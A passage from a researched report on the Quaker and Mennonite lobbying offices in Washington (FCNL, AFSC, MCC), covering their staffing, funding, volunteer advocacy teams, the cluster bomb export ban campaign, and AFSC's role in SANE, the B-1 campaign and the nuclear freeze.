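Long-serving staff have helped these offices as much as money has. Delton Franz ran the MCC office for its first 26 years, and only five people have led FCNL since 1943. Bridget Moix, who leads it now, first appeared in FCNL's lobbying disclosures in 2003. She is in 30 of the 84 filings, according to Legis1, so she evidently left for much of that time and then returned. A lobbyist who remembers the last fight over a weapon knows which arguments worked and which congressional aides have since become members of Congress.

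Most of FCNL's staff have not been there long. Its employees' average age was 38 in 2025. FCNL had 61 employees at the end of 2024 and 57 a year later, but its lobbying arm alone employed 81 people at some point in 2024. The assistantships probably account for much of the difference. They give young adults almost a year of paid work in Washington and give FCNL new staff to train in its own methods.

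FCNL trains others where they live. Since 2015 its Advocacy Corps has had 185 members aged 19 to 30, who each spend about ten months organizing people in their own area to lobby Congress. Rachel Overstreet, a member of the Choctaw Nation, joined in 2022 and later became FCNL's lobbyist on Native American policy. Sergio Mata-Cisneros became an intern and then an assistant at FCNL, and now works for a food bank in New Mexico. Most members must end up working elsewhere, as he did, because FCNL has only 57 employees. FCNL spends about 9 percent of its lobbying budget on young adult programs, and other organizations get much of the benefit.

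### Several issues under one roof

When Congress isn't dealing with nuclear weapons, FCNL can keep its supporters busy on other issues, while a lobby that works only on nuclear weapons has little to offer them. FCNL's volunteer Advocacy Teams worked on criminal justice in 2016, Pentagon spending in 2017, the danger of war with North Korea in 2018, and peacebuilding money in 2023. The volunteers visit the same congressional offices each year, so the staff already know them when a nuclear issue comes up. Amor credits these relationships with getting the teams a hearing on Gaza in offices that other groups found difficult. This is FCNL's own account, but it is plausible that an aide would rather meet people who came last year.

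New issues also bring in new people. Susan Burt, a Quaker in Normal, Illinois, had known of FCNL since 1980 but organized a team only after she heard that the 2025 campaign would be about Gaza. It attracted Methodists, Mennonites, Catholics, Unitarians and people with no church.

Staff can move between subjects too. Allen Hester, FCNL's lobbyist on nuclear disarmament and Pentagon spending, also lobbied on a voting bill in the second quarter of 2026. This is a sensible use of a small staff, although it leaves less time for arms control.

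### Do the offices fit the theory of abeyance?

Verta Taylor's *Social Movement Continuity* (1989) sets out a sociological theory of how movements survive periods when they have lost most of their followers. Taylor found that a small group, the National Woman's Party, had kept the American women's movement going between 1945 and the mid-1960s, though many histories had treated the movement as dead in those years. The party relied on a few wealthy supporters and a house on Capitol Hill. Taylor called this condition "abeyance". When a mass movement returned in the 1960s, the party gave it a network of experienced activists, a goal in the Equal Rights Amendment, and a sense of belonging to an older struggle.

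Taylor identified five features that help an organization do this: longevity, intensely committed members, exclusive membership, centralized decision-making, and a rich culture of its own that makes belonging rewarding. Some of these features also had drawbacks for the National Woman's Party. Its members were mostly white, well-off and getting older, and it did little to attract anyone else.

The peace church offices have lasted, their core supporters are committed, and worship gives Quakers and Mennonites a common life that no lobby could create for itself. The offices also keep working when they get few results. In 2025 and 2026, a working group of Baltimore Yearly Meeting joined the Friends Committee on National Legislation in asking Congress to act on the expiry of the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, the first use of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear budget. Congress did not act,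 but the group took some comfort in better relations with its representatives.

The theory fits badly on exclusiveness. FCNL's governors are Quakers, and FCNL reports that 26 yearly meetings and seven national Quaker organizations appoint most of its General Committee. But anyone can join its wider following. FCNL had about 140,000 people on its contact list at the end of 2025, almost twice the number of Quakers in the United States and Canada in 2014. Decisions are not especially centralized either, at least at FCNL, which consults congregations before setting its priorities.

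The larger difference is that the National Woman's Party was the remnant of a mass movement, while the churches were pacifist for centuries before the antinuclear movement began. Their purpose doesn't depend on a nuclear disarmament movement, and they don't collapse when one ends. "Abeyance" fairly describes the American antinuclear movement between its peaks, but the offices worked through those years as usual.

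### Survivors and the groups that closed

The features that three surviving offices share didn't necessarily keep them open, since groups that closed may have had them too. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo addressed this problem in *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (1995) by following American peace groups from 1988 to 1992, as the Cold War ended, and comparing those that closed with those that survived.

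Such a comparison matters because the offices had advantages in 1988 that had nothing to do with religion. New organizations of all kinds fail more often than old ones, a pattern sociologists call the "liability of newness". In 1988, the year before the Berlin Wall fell, AFSC was 71 years old, FCNL was 45 and the MCC office was 20. Many local peace groups had started only a few years earlier, during the nuclear freeze campaign. A secular group with a long history, paid staff and a broad set of issues might have survived just as well.

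A nuclear lobby can evidently stay open for sixty years without a religious base. The Federation of American Scientists dates from 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World in 1962, and it still lobbies on nuclear weapons and raises money for congressional candidates. The council seems to operate on a much smaller scale than FCNL. Legis1 puts the council's lobbying spending at $40,000 in the first quarter of 2025, though comparing that with FCNL's $1 million is unfair because the council doesn't work on immigration or farm bills.

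### When a foundation leaves

Secular nuclear policy groups have often depended on a few foundations. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risks, announced that it would leave the field. It based this decision on where its money could do the most good, although nuclear weapons remained. Research groups that relied on its grants had to find other money or cut staff.

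FCNL is less exposed to a decision of this kind. Grantable's *Fcnl Education Fund*, which draws on tax filings, reports $7.1 million in grants to FCNL's sister charity from 57 grantmakers between 2019 and 2025. That is about $1 million a year, while FCNL as a whole raised $8.5 million in its 2025 fiscal year. The largest grantmaker, the Fulk Family Foundation, gave $1.46 million over six years, a yearly average of less than 3 percent of that $8.5 million. Some of the others, such as Vanguard Charitable, only pass on gifts from individuals. AFSC received 13 percent of its 2025 revenue from foundations and 7 percent from governments.

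But an organization can survive while its nuclear work shrinks. FCNL's foundation donors include Ploughshares and the Colombe Peace Foundation, which both fund work on peace and nuclear weapons. If they stopped funding nuclear work, as MacArthur did, FCNL would stay open, but its General Committee would have to decide whether to spend unrestricted gifts on nuclear lobbying or other work. FCNL is unlikely to abandon nuclear lobbying entirely, because it has a religious commitment to disarmament.

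### The quarrel over AFSC

An organization can also last by moving away from the people who created it, and some Quakers think AFSC has done so. During the Cold War it came to rely more on professional staff and less on Quaker volunteers. It also gave up the work camps where young Quakers had got to know it. In June 1979 a cover article in *The New Republic* accused AFSC of abandoning pacifism. That summer, at a large Quaker gathering in Richmond, Indiana, the economist Kenneth Boulding and others called for a more clearly Quaker approach to public issues, and 130 Quakers signed a letter of criticism to AFSC's board.

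Guenter Lewy, a conservative political scientist, made the fullest version of the charge in *Peace and Revolution* (1988). He argued that during the Vietnam War, AFSC and other American pacifist groups went from opposing all violence to excusing it when left-wing revolutionaries were responsible. Chuck Fager, a Quaker writer, answered the book with a collection of essays, *Quaker Service at the Crossroads*, but he shared some of the concern. In 2010 he described AFSC as "divorced" from Quaker religious life after decades of drift toward "a lefty secularism".

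On pacifism, AFSC's defenders can reasonably reply that working with people who live under an oppressive government does not mean approving of the violence some of them use. AFSC still calls nonviolence "the way to resolve conflict", and it had worked on both sides of wars long before Vietnam. Lewy's charge holds only if sympathy for a movement's aims became tolerance of its methods, which has to be judged case by case.

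The complaint that AFSC is distant from Quakers is harder to dismiss. Only Quakers may belong to the corporation that formally governs it, and yearly meetings appoint some of the corporation's members. But staff rather than meetings choose what AFSC lobbies for, and most of its money probably comes from people who aren't Quakers. It received $40.7 million in 2025 from bequests and contributions to current work. If all of that had come from Quakers in the United States and Canada, they would have given an average of more than $500 each, children included.

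This probably makes AFSC safer than FCNL if Quaker congregations keep shrinking or fall out with it, but it also weakens AFSC's claim to speak for them. A senator's aide may find it worth hearing from an experienced agency with Quaker roots and many non-Quaker supporters, but that is different from hearing from a church.

### An older base

FCNL has a milder form of the same problem. In 2025, its governors were 64 years old on average, 26 years older than its staff. About 47 percent of the staff identified as Indigenous, Black or people of color, compared with 10 percent of the governors. The staff does the daily work, but the governors approve the priorities and presumably give or bequeath more of the money.

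Bequests may hide how serious this is. Quaker membership has been falling since the 1960s, so some of today's bequests come from a generation much larger than the ones after it. Bequests could stay high for years and then fall. To find successors to these donors, FCNL opened its first campus chapters in 2024 and had ten by the end of 2025. In 2025 it also added about 31,000 email addresses, but its contact list still shrank by almost a quarter, and its supporters published 107 letters and opinion pieces, down from 192 in 2023.

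FCNL has also cut costs. Its lobbying arm's spending fell by 9 percent in the year to June 2025, while revenue fell by a quarter, from $7.1 million to $5.3 million. In its annual report, FCNL says it "right-sized" itself to get closer to a balanced budget. The lobbying arm still finished the year with a surplus of almost $1.5 million, so the cuts look more like a precaution than a sign of financial trouble.

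FCNL's list of bills gives little sign that having a building, an endowment and elderly donors has made it avoid controversy. In the second quarter of 2026 it lobbied on a resolution recognizing a genocide in Gaza and on the Slash the Pentagon Budget Act, both risky choices for a group that wants Republican allies. Its caution is easier to see in how long it takes to adopt a new position, such as the one on abortion.

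## How the lobbying is done

In September 2006 the Senate voted 70 to 30 against limits on cluster bombs. Two and a half years later Congress permanently banned nearly all exports of them. The work of FCNL, AFSC and MCC on the issue shows most of what a Washington office does, from noticing a problem to the passage of a law.

A cluster bomb scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode when they land and can kill a farmer or a child decades later.

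### Cluster bombs, from first notice to law

The church agencies MCC and AFSC learned about the problem early because their staff began working in Laos in the mid-1970s, soon after the United States had dropped about 270 million bomblets there. Legacies of War, a group that campaigns on the bombing's aftermath, says these workers told the US embassy and congressional offices what they had seen. In 1981 a Lao farmer gave an MCC worker, Linda Gehman Peachey, the shattered head of a hoe. His wife had struck a bomblet with it the day before and died, leaving 11 children. According to Anabaptist World's *Cluster bombs, Mennonites and a moment for witness*, he asked Peachey to tell the story in America so that it wouldn't happen to others. Congress didn't limit cluster bomb exports for another 26 years, so eyewitness reports evidently weren't enough.

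In Washington, monitoring is mostly desk work. FCNL advertises for assistants to attend committee hearings and coalition meetings and to analyze documents. The staff can't follow everything. FCNL's job notice *Legislative Director for Foreign Policy* (2026) lists only three lead lobbyists under the director, one each for the Middle East, nuclear weapons and Pentagon spending, and peacebuilding. Church offices therefore rely on each other for news. Eshleman found that in the 1990s the heads of offices in the Washington Interreligious Staff Community met every month to share information.

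All three organizations already opposed cluster bombs, so the harder decision was how much to ask Congress for. Israel's use of the weapon in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 had brought the issue to the Senate, where Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy proposed an amendment to limit both American use and exports. The Forward's *Democrats Fail in Bid To Curb Cluster Bombs* reports that all 55 Republicans and 15 of the 44 Democrats who voted opposed the amendment.

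A lobbyist can use a defeat like that as a first count of likely votes. The next evidence comes from cosponsors, the legislators who formally add their names to a bill, and from what aides say in meetings. David Culp, who lobbied for FCNL on nuclear weapons, kept a list of undecided senators. Feinstein and Leahy reintroduced their proposal in February 2007. By July it had 11 cosponsors, none of whom had voted against it the year before, so there was no sign yet that anyone had changed sides.

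Two days after the bill was introduced, AFSC, FCNL and MCC joined 14 other organizations in a letter asking senators to cosponsor it. The letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2007), was headed "Attention: Foreign Policy and Defense Aides", the people likely to read it, and gave them the bill number, a page of facts and a single request. The other signers included Amnesty International, Oxfam and the Presbyterians' Washington office, so an aide could see that support for the bill extended well beyond pacifists.

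Meanwhile Scott Stedjan, an FCNL lobbyist, was working with the offices of both senators. At the end of June, Leahy added a narrower provision to the State Department and foreign aid funding bill, restricting exports but not American use. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill almost unanimously, and Stedjan told the news agency Inter Press Service that Republican support in committee gave it "a very good chance" of passing (*Will U.S. Finally End Cluster Bomb Exports?*, Common Dreams, 2007). In 2006 opponents had only needed to vote down an amendment, but now they would have to remove a clause from a spending bill that Congress needed to pass.

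The provision's wording also helped. It allowed exports only of cluster weapons with a failure rate of 1 percent or less, and only if the buyer agreed not to use them where civilians were known to be present. FCNL's *Yearning for an update on cluster bombs?* (2009) traces the 1 percent figure to a 2001 Pentagon policy on which cluster weapons the military would buy. The Pentagon could hardly call its own standard unreasonable, but very little of its stockpile met it, so the provision came close to banning exports.

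The campaign also found witnesses whom Congress would not assume were pacifists. In November 2007, Human Rights Watch's *Mother of Dead Marine, Rep. Jim Moran, Nobel Laureate Jody Williams* (2007) announced an event near the Capitol with Lynn Bradach, whose son had died in Iraq when an American bomblet exploded. A month later Congress passed the export ban for one year as part of a $560 billion spending bill. Lora Lumpe, an FCNL lobbyist who also coordinated the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, called it "a good first step" in another Inter Press Service report, which Common Dreams (2007) republished. Because Lumpe held both roles, FCNL was helping to run the coalition as well as signing its letters.

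Congress made the ban permanent in March 2009. The campaigners then turned to American use of the weapon, which was harder to restrict. Common Dreams (2009) carried their call for supporters around the country to telephone the Senate on March 30. FCNL was also seeking cosponsors for a new bill on use, but the bill never became law.

It is hard to say how much FCNL contributed to the export ban. The war in Lebanon put the issue on the agenda, and Leahy was a committed sponsor who might have written the same clause without help. There is better evidence for a smaller success, which Weiss-Irwin (2009) describes in *Reflections from a Jr. Intern*. Russell Weiss-Irwin, a high school student who spent a week at FCNL in early 2009, heard at a staff meeting reviewing recent successes that a senator had read out FCNL's question on cluster bombs word for word at Hillary Clinton's confirmation hearing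 as secretary of state. An overworked Senate office will sometimes use a good question written by someone else, and a lobby can check afterwards whether it did.

The president could waive the ban, and in 2023 President Biden did so to send cluster bombs to Ukraine. The House rejected three amendments against such transfers that year, with 147, 160 and 178 votes in favor. FCNL (2023) compared the votes and found that 214 members, 114 of them Republicans, had supported at least one amendment. Those members are useful for lobbyists to visit, but the count overstates support for a general ban, because the first amendment concerned only Ukraine and some members probably objected to the war more than to the weapon.

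### Where the time goes

Staff of the MCC office estimated that they spent only 5 to 15 percent of their time talking directly with officials. J. Daryl Byler, the director, gave the 5 percent figure. About 70 percent of their time went to informing the office's constituents and helping them speak to the government. Staff published the *Washington Memo* six times a year, ran seminars for church members, and arranged for visitors and returning MCC workers to meet members of Congress or testify.

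These figures are staff estimates, and the categories overlap. Time spent preparing a relief worker to testify, for example, counts as constituent work, though the purpose is to influence Congress. Eshleman also relays a less flattering explanation for the small share of time spent with officials, which is that most religious lobbyists lacked the close relationships that make direct contact effective. Almost all religious lobbies, 94 percent in one survey, did contact officials directly.

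FCNL seems to divide its effort in a similar way, although it exists to lobby. Amor reports that advocacy and outreach took 48 percent of FCNL's program spending in fiscal year 2025, compared with 31 percent for legislative and educational work. Its staff made 583 lobbying visits in 2025, or about two a month for each of the 23 lobbyists it registered that autumn. The count presumably leaves out phone calls and emails, which may be as effective.

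Some of the conversations take place outside Congress. In *debunking myths on lobbying...and my last mtg with the State Department* (2009), an FCNL lobbyist described meetings at the State Department as among the most exciting of her job. Other conversations hardly look like lobbying. Weiss-Irwin's job was to phone the foreign policy aides of House committee members and invite them to a panel with ambassadors on how diplomacy and aid could prevent wars. He came away thinking that most lobbyists influence members of Congress by giving them information they don't have time to find.

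### Trust and witnesses

Aides usually rely on a lobbyist's information without checking it, so they have to trust the lobbyist. FCNL can't offer senators campaign money, which makes its reputation for accuracy one of its few sources of influence. A single misleading claim could lead an office to refuse to deal with it for years.

The best evidence that FCNL earned such a reputation concerns Edward Snyder, who led it for much of the Cold War. Senator Mark Hatfield's legislative director told Allen Hertzke that Snyder was the "best" of all the lobbyists. "He is trusted and dispassionate," the aide said. "The Senator will call him." The last remark is the most significant because lobbyists normally have to do the calling, and Hatfield chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee for much of the 1980s. But Hatfield was close to being a pacifist himself, so the praise shows that Snyder was useful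 to an ally, which is easier than persuading an opponent.

Delton Franz of the MCC office had a similar reputation for being "very low-key". Some Mennonite writers thought this style made their office distinctive. Eshleman disagreed, because a Senate committee aide had praised the "low key approach" of church lobbyists in general. The Quaker name may also help. Rachel Overstreet, an FCNL lobbyist, says that when she tells congressional staff whom she represents, they "always ask about oats" and drop their preconceptions.

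The relief workers who visit Washington give the offices another kind of credibility. Patricia Erb, a missionary's daughter whom the Argentine military abducted and tortured in 1976, was one of the MCC office's most notable witnesses. Someone like her can answer questions that can't be answered from a policy paper, such as what the soldiers said. Eshleman surveyed nine other groups in 1998, and three of them, including AFSC, reported bringing more field workers to Washington each year than MCC did. James Matlack, who ran AFSC's office, told him that most of its visitors were staff based overseas. A House Foreign Affairs aide had earlier named Lutherans, Catholics and Quakers as the most active in using their foreign connections.

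### Advocacy Teams

FCNL started seven Advocacy Teams in June 2015 to lobby for the nuclear deal with Iran. By 2025 it had 138, with more than 1,500 members and at least one team in every state. FCNL staff train and brief the teams and hold a monthly call with them. The teams normally work on one foreign policy campaign a year, so that offices across the country receive the same request around the same time. In 2025, according to FCNL's account of the program, they added their first domestic issue, defending clean energy tax credits.

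FCNL gives its volunteers a fixed order for a visit. The group leader thanks the office for something the legislator has done, then makes "the ask", a request for one specific action. Members of the group explain why they care about it, listen to the reply, and repeat the request before they leave. They hand over a short document and write to the aide within three days. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting says that FCNL organizes lobbying only for bills with support from both parties. This is probably truer of its big lobby days than of its full list, which has included measures that few Republicans would support.

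The visit also produces information, some of which lobbyists on Capitol Hill may have been unable to get themselves. FCNL's *Advocacy Teams August 2025 Recess Guide* (2025) tells volunteers who drop in without an appointment to ask for the legislator's position and for the name of the aide in Washington who handles the issue. The volunteers then file a report with FCNL, whose lobbyists follow up with the office.

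According to FCNL, more than 3,200 constituents made 841 visits to congressional offices in 2025, compared with 721 visits in 2024 and 975 in 2023. They visited 272 offices, about half of those in Congress. Of these, 153 were Democratic and 119 were Republican, although Republicans held slightly more than half of the seats. Advocacy Teams made 466 of the visits. In one report FCNL says more than 2,200 people took part in the teams' visits, and in another it says nearly 1,000 team members did. Guests, or people who went more than once, might explain the difference.

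All these numbers measure activity, not results. A legislator can meet ten delegations and still vote as she had planned, and political scientists have had to run experiments to find out whether contact changes votes. FCNL's count of members of Congress to whom it is "close", which rose from four in 2023 to ten in 2025, comes nearer to measuring influence, but FCNL decides whom to include. FCNL (2019) said its aim was "not to add numbers on paper", then offered as proof of success that a bill to repeal a war authorization had gained a record number of cosponsors, "largely due to" its own work. Cosponsoring a bill is a public commitment, but it doesn't make the bill law, and other groups were also asking members to cosponsor.

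FCNL's argument for why the teams might matter is more persuasive than its counts. Most constituents who visit Congress want to talk about domestic issues, so a few people who come every year about foreign policy may stand out. Small numbers can also matter when a vote is close. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208, with four Republicans in favor, to pass a resolution to end American attacks on Iran (FCNL, 2026).

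The teams have wondered whether they were getting enough attention. Over the past year, more than a dozen of them have recruited local clergy and other religious leaders, first to sign a letter and then to join meetings. FCNL's *Advocacy Teams Organize Faith Leaders for Peace* (2026) reports that more than 600 signed, in 10 districts or states, and that more than 80 took part in 23 visits between May and August. Four House members, including James Clyburn of South Carolina, met the groups in person. A pastor with a large congregation may help a team more than another member would, because the legislator knows how many voters the pastor talks to every week.

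### Voting records

Lobbies also involve constituents by sending them voting records like those in the *Memo*. Eshleman cites a survey in which 66 percent of religious lobbies published such records, compared with 44 percent of all Washington lobbies. The MCC office usually chose 9 to 11 votes in each chamber and told *Memo* readers they could use the results when they wrote to or met their members of Congress.

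In several election years the *Memo* also suggested using the record to judge candidates. The records were a poor voting guide because they covered only sitting members, never challengers. The suggestion was also risky for a charity, since a list of good and bad votes that arrives in October can look like an endorsement even if it isn't meant as one. The office published a record every year from 1970 to 1995, then switched to every second year because it feared that publishing one in an election year would endanger MCC's tax status. FCNL, which is not a charity, still offers voting records on its website.

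Scoring legislators' votes can damage the goodwill a lobby depends on. A Republican whom the lobby has marked wrong on nine votes out of ten may be reluctant to meet its staff about the one where they might agree.

### Pacifists and partial measures

Nobody in Congress proposes to abolish the armed forces, so a pacifist lobby works on bills that fall far short of what it believes. In 1984 Delton Franz told Hertzke that his office would have preferred a cut in military spending but had to settle on a freeze "in order to be relevant and effective." In the 1990s Byler faced the same choice over the Code of Conduct for Arms Transfers, a proposal to stop sending American weapons to dictatorships and governments that abuse human rights. His office told Congress that it objected to all arms transfers but supported the code as a step in the right direction.

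Byler stated the pacifist position and the compromise together, so nobody could mistake one for the other. Franz's freeze, however, became the office's official request, and an aide who heard only that request might have thought the Mennonites were content with the current level of spending.

The cluster bomb letter of 2007 went further than either. It asked senators to support a bill that would limit the weapons to "clearly defined military targets". Three pacifist organizations thus signed a text that accepted the bombing of soldiers. In 1966 Dwight King, a graduate student whose report helped shape the MCC office, had advised Mennonites in Washington to stay away from "just war" thinking, the tradition that permits some wars and sets rules for fighting them. One of its main rules is to distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

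Mennonites who opposed political involvement had warned about this since before the office opened. Many of them held that God had given the state the sword to keep order outside the church, and that Christians should neither use the sword nor advise on its use. Guy Hershberger's description of a church lobby as a "perversion" came partly from this belief. On this view, people who help write the rules for a weapon share responsibility for whatever the rules allow. They also give up their refusal to choose between weapons, which was the one thing that made them worth hearing.

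Titus Peachey, Linda's husband, faced the objection in person in 2001, when he went to Geneva for MCC to speak about Laos at a meeting on the laws of war. He recalls on the website of Mennonite Church USA that a Pentagon official asked him, "what kind of bombs should we use?" A pacifist has no answer to that, and Peachey began to wonder whether he could be useful there.

Two Mennonite thinkers had answered this before the office existed. Elmer Neufeld wrote in 1958 that a Christian in politics "should expect tensions and compromises", and that loving one's neighbors meant taking their interests as seriously as one's own. John Howard Yoder argued in 1964 that a Christian witness would never make the state perfect but could press it to improve, one issue at a time. The Lao farmer's request strengthens their argument. He wanted other families to be spared, and an export ban might spare some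 of them even if every army kept its other bombs.

The reply is convincing as long as the partial measure doesn't make the next one harder to achieve. The cluster bomb campaign gives mixed evidence on this. Nearly 100 countries signed a treaty against the weapons in 2008, after persistent work by campaigners who were more used to such meetings than Peachey. The United States did not sign. A rule about failure rates also allows new cluster bombs that fail less often. In February 2026, AFSC, FCNL and MCC were among 36 organizations that urged Congress in a letter to stop a new American purchase of cluster bombs (FCNL, 2026).

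Peachey kept lobbying, and when Biden sent cluster bombs to Ukraine in 2023, Peachey wrote an article asking Mennonites to contact their senators, their representatives and the White House. He also wrote that their faith took them "beyond banning one specific weapon system", because war itself was wrong.

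## How the American Friends Service Committee helped start larger campaigns

AFSC has probably had its widest effect on arms policy through campaigns that other people ended up running. A mass campaign needs money and staff before it has members to provide them, and during the Cold War AFSC already had both. In 1954 it employed 381 people, only 56 of them abroad. In 1959 it spent 49 percent of its cash donations on trying to change American foreign policy, about twice the share that went to relief and development overseas. Its regional peace secretaries had salaries, offices and local contacts, and were given considerable freedom to use them as they saw fit.

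If an idea caught on, people with no tie to AFSC joined the campaign and soon outnumbered its staff. Stewart Meacham, who became AFSC's national peace secretary in 1960, thought campaigns should grow this way. He wanted AFSC to start local groups that would grow into organizations over which it "cannot and should not exercise control".

Turn Toward Peace, a campaign begun in 1961 to set up a peace group in every American community, failed. Every major peace organization endorsed it, but only two, one of them AFSC, gave it much money or staff time. Its chairman, the socialist Norman Thomas, insisted on central control so that leftists or pacifists couldn't take it over. In 1962 Meacham pushed AFSC to pull out, which effectively ended the campaign. SANE, the B-1 campaign and the nuclear freeze all got much further, so judging AFSC's method by them alone would overstate its reliability.

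### *Speak Truth to Power*

AFSC also tried to supply the peace movement with ideas. In 1954 Robert Pickus, its peace secretary in Chicago, complained in a memo that AFSC's writing on foreign policy proposed only limited reforms. AFSC responded with *Speak Truth to Power*, a 70-page pamphlet published in 1955. Stephen Cary, who had worked in the camps for conscientious objectors during the Second World War, wrote most of it, with help from a committee of 13 that included the pacifist organizer A. J. Muste, Pickus, and Clarence Pickett, who had led AFSC in the 1940s.

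The pamphlet argued that preparing for war was destroying democracy at home, citing the wartime internment of Japanese Americans and peacetime conscription. The writers would rather have given up American military strength and accepted the risks than kept it and lost democracy. They were vaguer about how nonviolent action would work in place of military strength.

AFSC promoted the pamphlet heavily. Norman Whitney, who took charge of its peace education in 1957, had another 25,000 copies printed, sent a play based on the text on two national tours and found money for a film. Religious and secular publications commented on it widely. The pamphlet's reach is weak evidence of how many readers it persuaded, and its title is now much better known than its argument.

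The campaigns that later drew large numbers asked for far less than the pamphlet did. SANE wanted an end to nuclear tests, and the freeze movement wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, which would have left each with thousands of them. The pamphlet probably mattered more to people who were already pacifists, some of whom thought that publishing it was not enough. Lawrence Scott, another peace secretary in the Chicago office, resigned in the spring of 1957 and published his resignation letter as "Words are Not Enough".

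### SANE

AFSC's history of its antinuclear work, republished by Divergences as *Seven decades of struggle for a nuclear-free world* (2017), says that the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) was "co-founded by AFSC". The basis for this claim is mostly Pickett's role. He and Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, called a meeting in New York on June 21, 1957. There, 27 people from business, science, labor, literature and the churches chose the group's name and decided to work for a test ban. Falzone (2012), in *SANE, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy*, describes Pickett as "of" AFSC, but he no longer ran it. History News Network's *An Anniversary to Celebrate If You Oppose War* more precisely calls him its former secretary.

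Other histories give AFSC less credit or none. Peace Action, which SANE eventually became, attributes the launch to a group of prominent Americans headed by Cousins and Pickett. Alexander Scott's *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)* (2024) starts the story with a meeting in Philadelphia that April, led by Cousins, and doesn't mention AFSC. Neither does historian Lawrence Wittner's encyclopedia article *Nuclear Protest Movements*.

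These accounts leave out Lawrence Scott, who had a large part in starting the meetings that produced SANE. He had just resigned from AFSC because he thought it too timid. The same meetings produced the Committee for Nonviolent Action, which suited him better, and that August he and ten others illegally entered the nuclear test site in Nevada. AFSC deserves some credit for Scott's experience and contacts, since it had paid him to work on peace for several years, but little for what he did after he resigned.

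AFSC therefore contributed to SANE through its people. Its former head co-founded SANE, and several of its staff later helped. A pamphlet from about 1960 by the Greater New York Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy lists Meacham and Robert Gilmore, AFSC's New York secretary, among its supporters. Neither Falzone nor Alexander Scott mentions any funding from AFSC or a decision by its board.

Cousins was at least as important as Pickett because he had a national magazine. Before the June meeting he had printed an appeal by Albert Schweitzer on the dangers of radiation, according to the University of Rochester. SANE introduced itself on November 15, 1957, with an advertisement in *The New York Times* whose sponsors included Eleanor Roosevelt and the theologian Paul Tillich. Local groups formed spontaneously to buy space for SANE's advertisements in other newspapers, according to the University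 of Pennsylvania's *SANE, Inc. Greater Philadelphia Council (Pa.) Records*. *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy* lists about 130 chapters and 25,000 supporters by the summer of 1958.

AFSC never controlled SANE. It was one of several older organizations that took part in SANE's first big march, in April 1958. When SANE decided in May 1960 to expel communists, Gilmore resigned in protest, but he could not change the policy. SANE kept lobbying for a test ban until the treaty of 1963, under leaders who had no obligation to AFSC.

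### The B-1 bomber

AFSC did far more for the campaign against the B-1, a supersonic bomber with movable wings that the Air Force wanted as a replacement for the B-52. It had already begun the research in 1969, when its NARMIC unit started to identify the companies that made weapons for the Vietnam War and map the connections between them. The information was unclassified but hard to get, so AFSC paid for access to a specialized service, according to AFSC's *Publishers of the truth*. NARMIC turned its findings into pamphlets, slide shows and guides for local activists.

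In the fall of 1973 AFSC joined with Clergy and Laity Concerned, a religious peace group from the Vietnam years, to start the Stop the B-1 Bomber: National Peace Conversion Campaign. Terry Provance of AFSC and Carol Ness of Clergy and Laity Concerned directed it together. A former regional peace secretary recalls in AFSC's *I was a Staff Member* that the campaign was the main work of AFSC's disarmament program for more than three years. AFSC staff in the Northeast wrote a booklet, "Billions for Bombers", in 1974, and Tri-College Libraries also has the script of a slide show called "The Supersonic Swing-Wing Swindle".

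The campaigners chose arguments that didn't depend on pacifism. A poster in the Oakland Museum of California warns of environmental damage and windfall profits for military contractors, and gives the addresses of both sponsors. A campaigner told a reporter for The Harvard Crimson's *Nationwide Group Opposes Funding for B-1* that the plane might serve in another war like Vietnam. "Conversion" meant spending the bomber's budget on civilian goods and services, which was presumably also an answer to workers who feared for their jobs. Other organizations helped, including FCNL, whose newsletters on the subject are in Boston College's *Stop the B-1 Bomber National Peace Conversion Campaign, newsletters of allied organizations*.

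In June 1976, while running for president, Jimmy Carter told the Democratic platform committee that the B-1 was wasteful and that Congress shouldn't fund it. After Carter won, Provance expected the military and its suppliers to press him to change his mind, and proposed a Quaker vigil near Carter's home in Plains, Georgia. AFSC's committees approved the idea within about two weeks, which was quick by Quaker standards. The mayor of Plains had never heard of a permit for such an event, so he let the two organizers type one themselves. On December 18, more than 60 people stood in a small park across from Carter's house. He came over and shook hands with each of them, and his mother took a candle and stayed for the last hour.

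The following February, campaigners held more than 165 demonstrations on a single day. Carter cancelled the bomber in June 1977. The former peace secretary, who helped organize the vigil, calls its effect on Carter's decisions "partial" and says it was only a small part of the effort against the B-1. That assessment is fair, because Carter had opposed the plane before the vigil and had an alternative in cruise missiles, which the existing B-52s could carry. The campaign may have made it harder for him to go back on his word, but his reasons for cancelling the plane didn't depend on the campaign.

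The cancellation stopped production, though the prototypes kept flying. Ronald Reagan revived the program in 1981, and the Air Force eventually got 100 bombers. An article on vLex, a legal database, puts the cost at $28 billion and says the money went to 5,200 companies in 48 states. It also says that the military and the contractors became expert at selling the plane on economic grounds in the mid-1970s, as Congress grew more doubtful. So members of Congress were being told how much of the money would reach their states at the same time as AFSC was telling people how much the B-1 wasted.

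AFSC and its partner, Clergy and Laity Concerned, kept control of this campaign throughout, and no independent organization grew out of it. Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *National Peace Conversion Campaign Collected Records* end in 1977. When Reagan brought the bomber back, peace groups had to organize against it again, and by then many were working on the freeze. The partnership between AFSC and Clergy and Laity Concerned survived and became useful within three years.

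### The call for a nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg got into arms control after taking a temporary job in 1968 as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, where she "got hooked," as she put it, on what she was typing. By the late 1970s she was a defense researcher who often spoke to American peace groups. In December 1979 she gave a ten-minute speech to about 600 people at a meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an antinuclear coalition. The coalition's main backers were AFSC, Clergy and Laity Concerned and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, an older religious pacifist group.

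All three already wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told the meeting most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. The demand to stop thus came from AFSC and its allies, and Forsberg made it popular by applying it to both countries.

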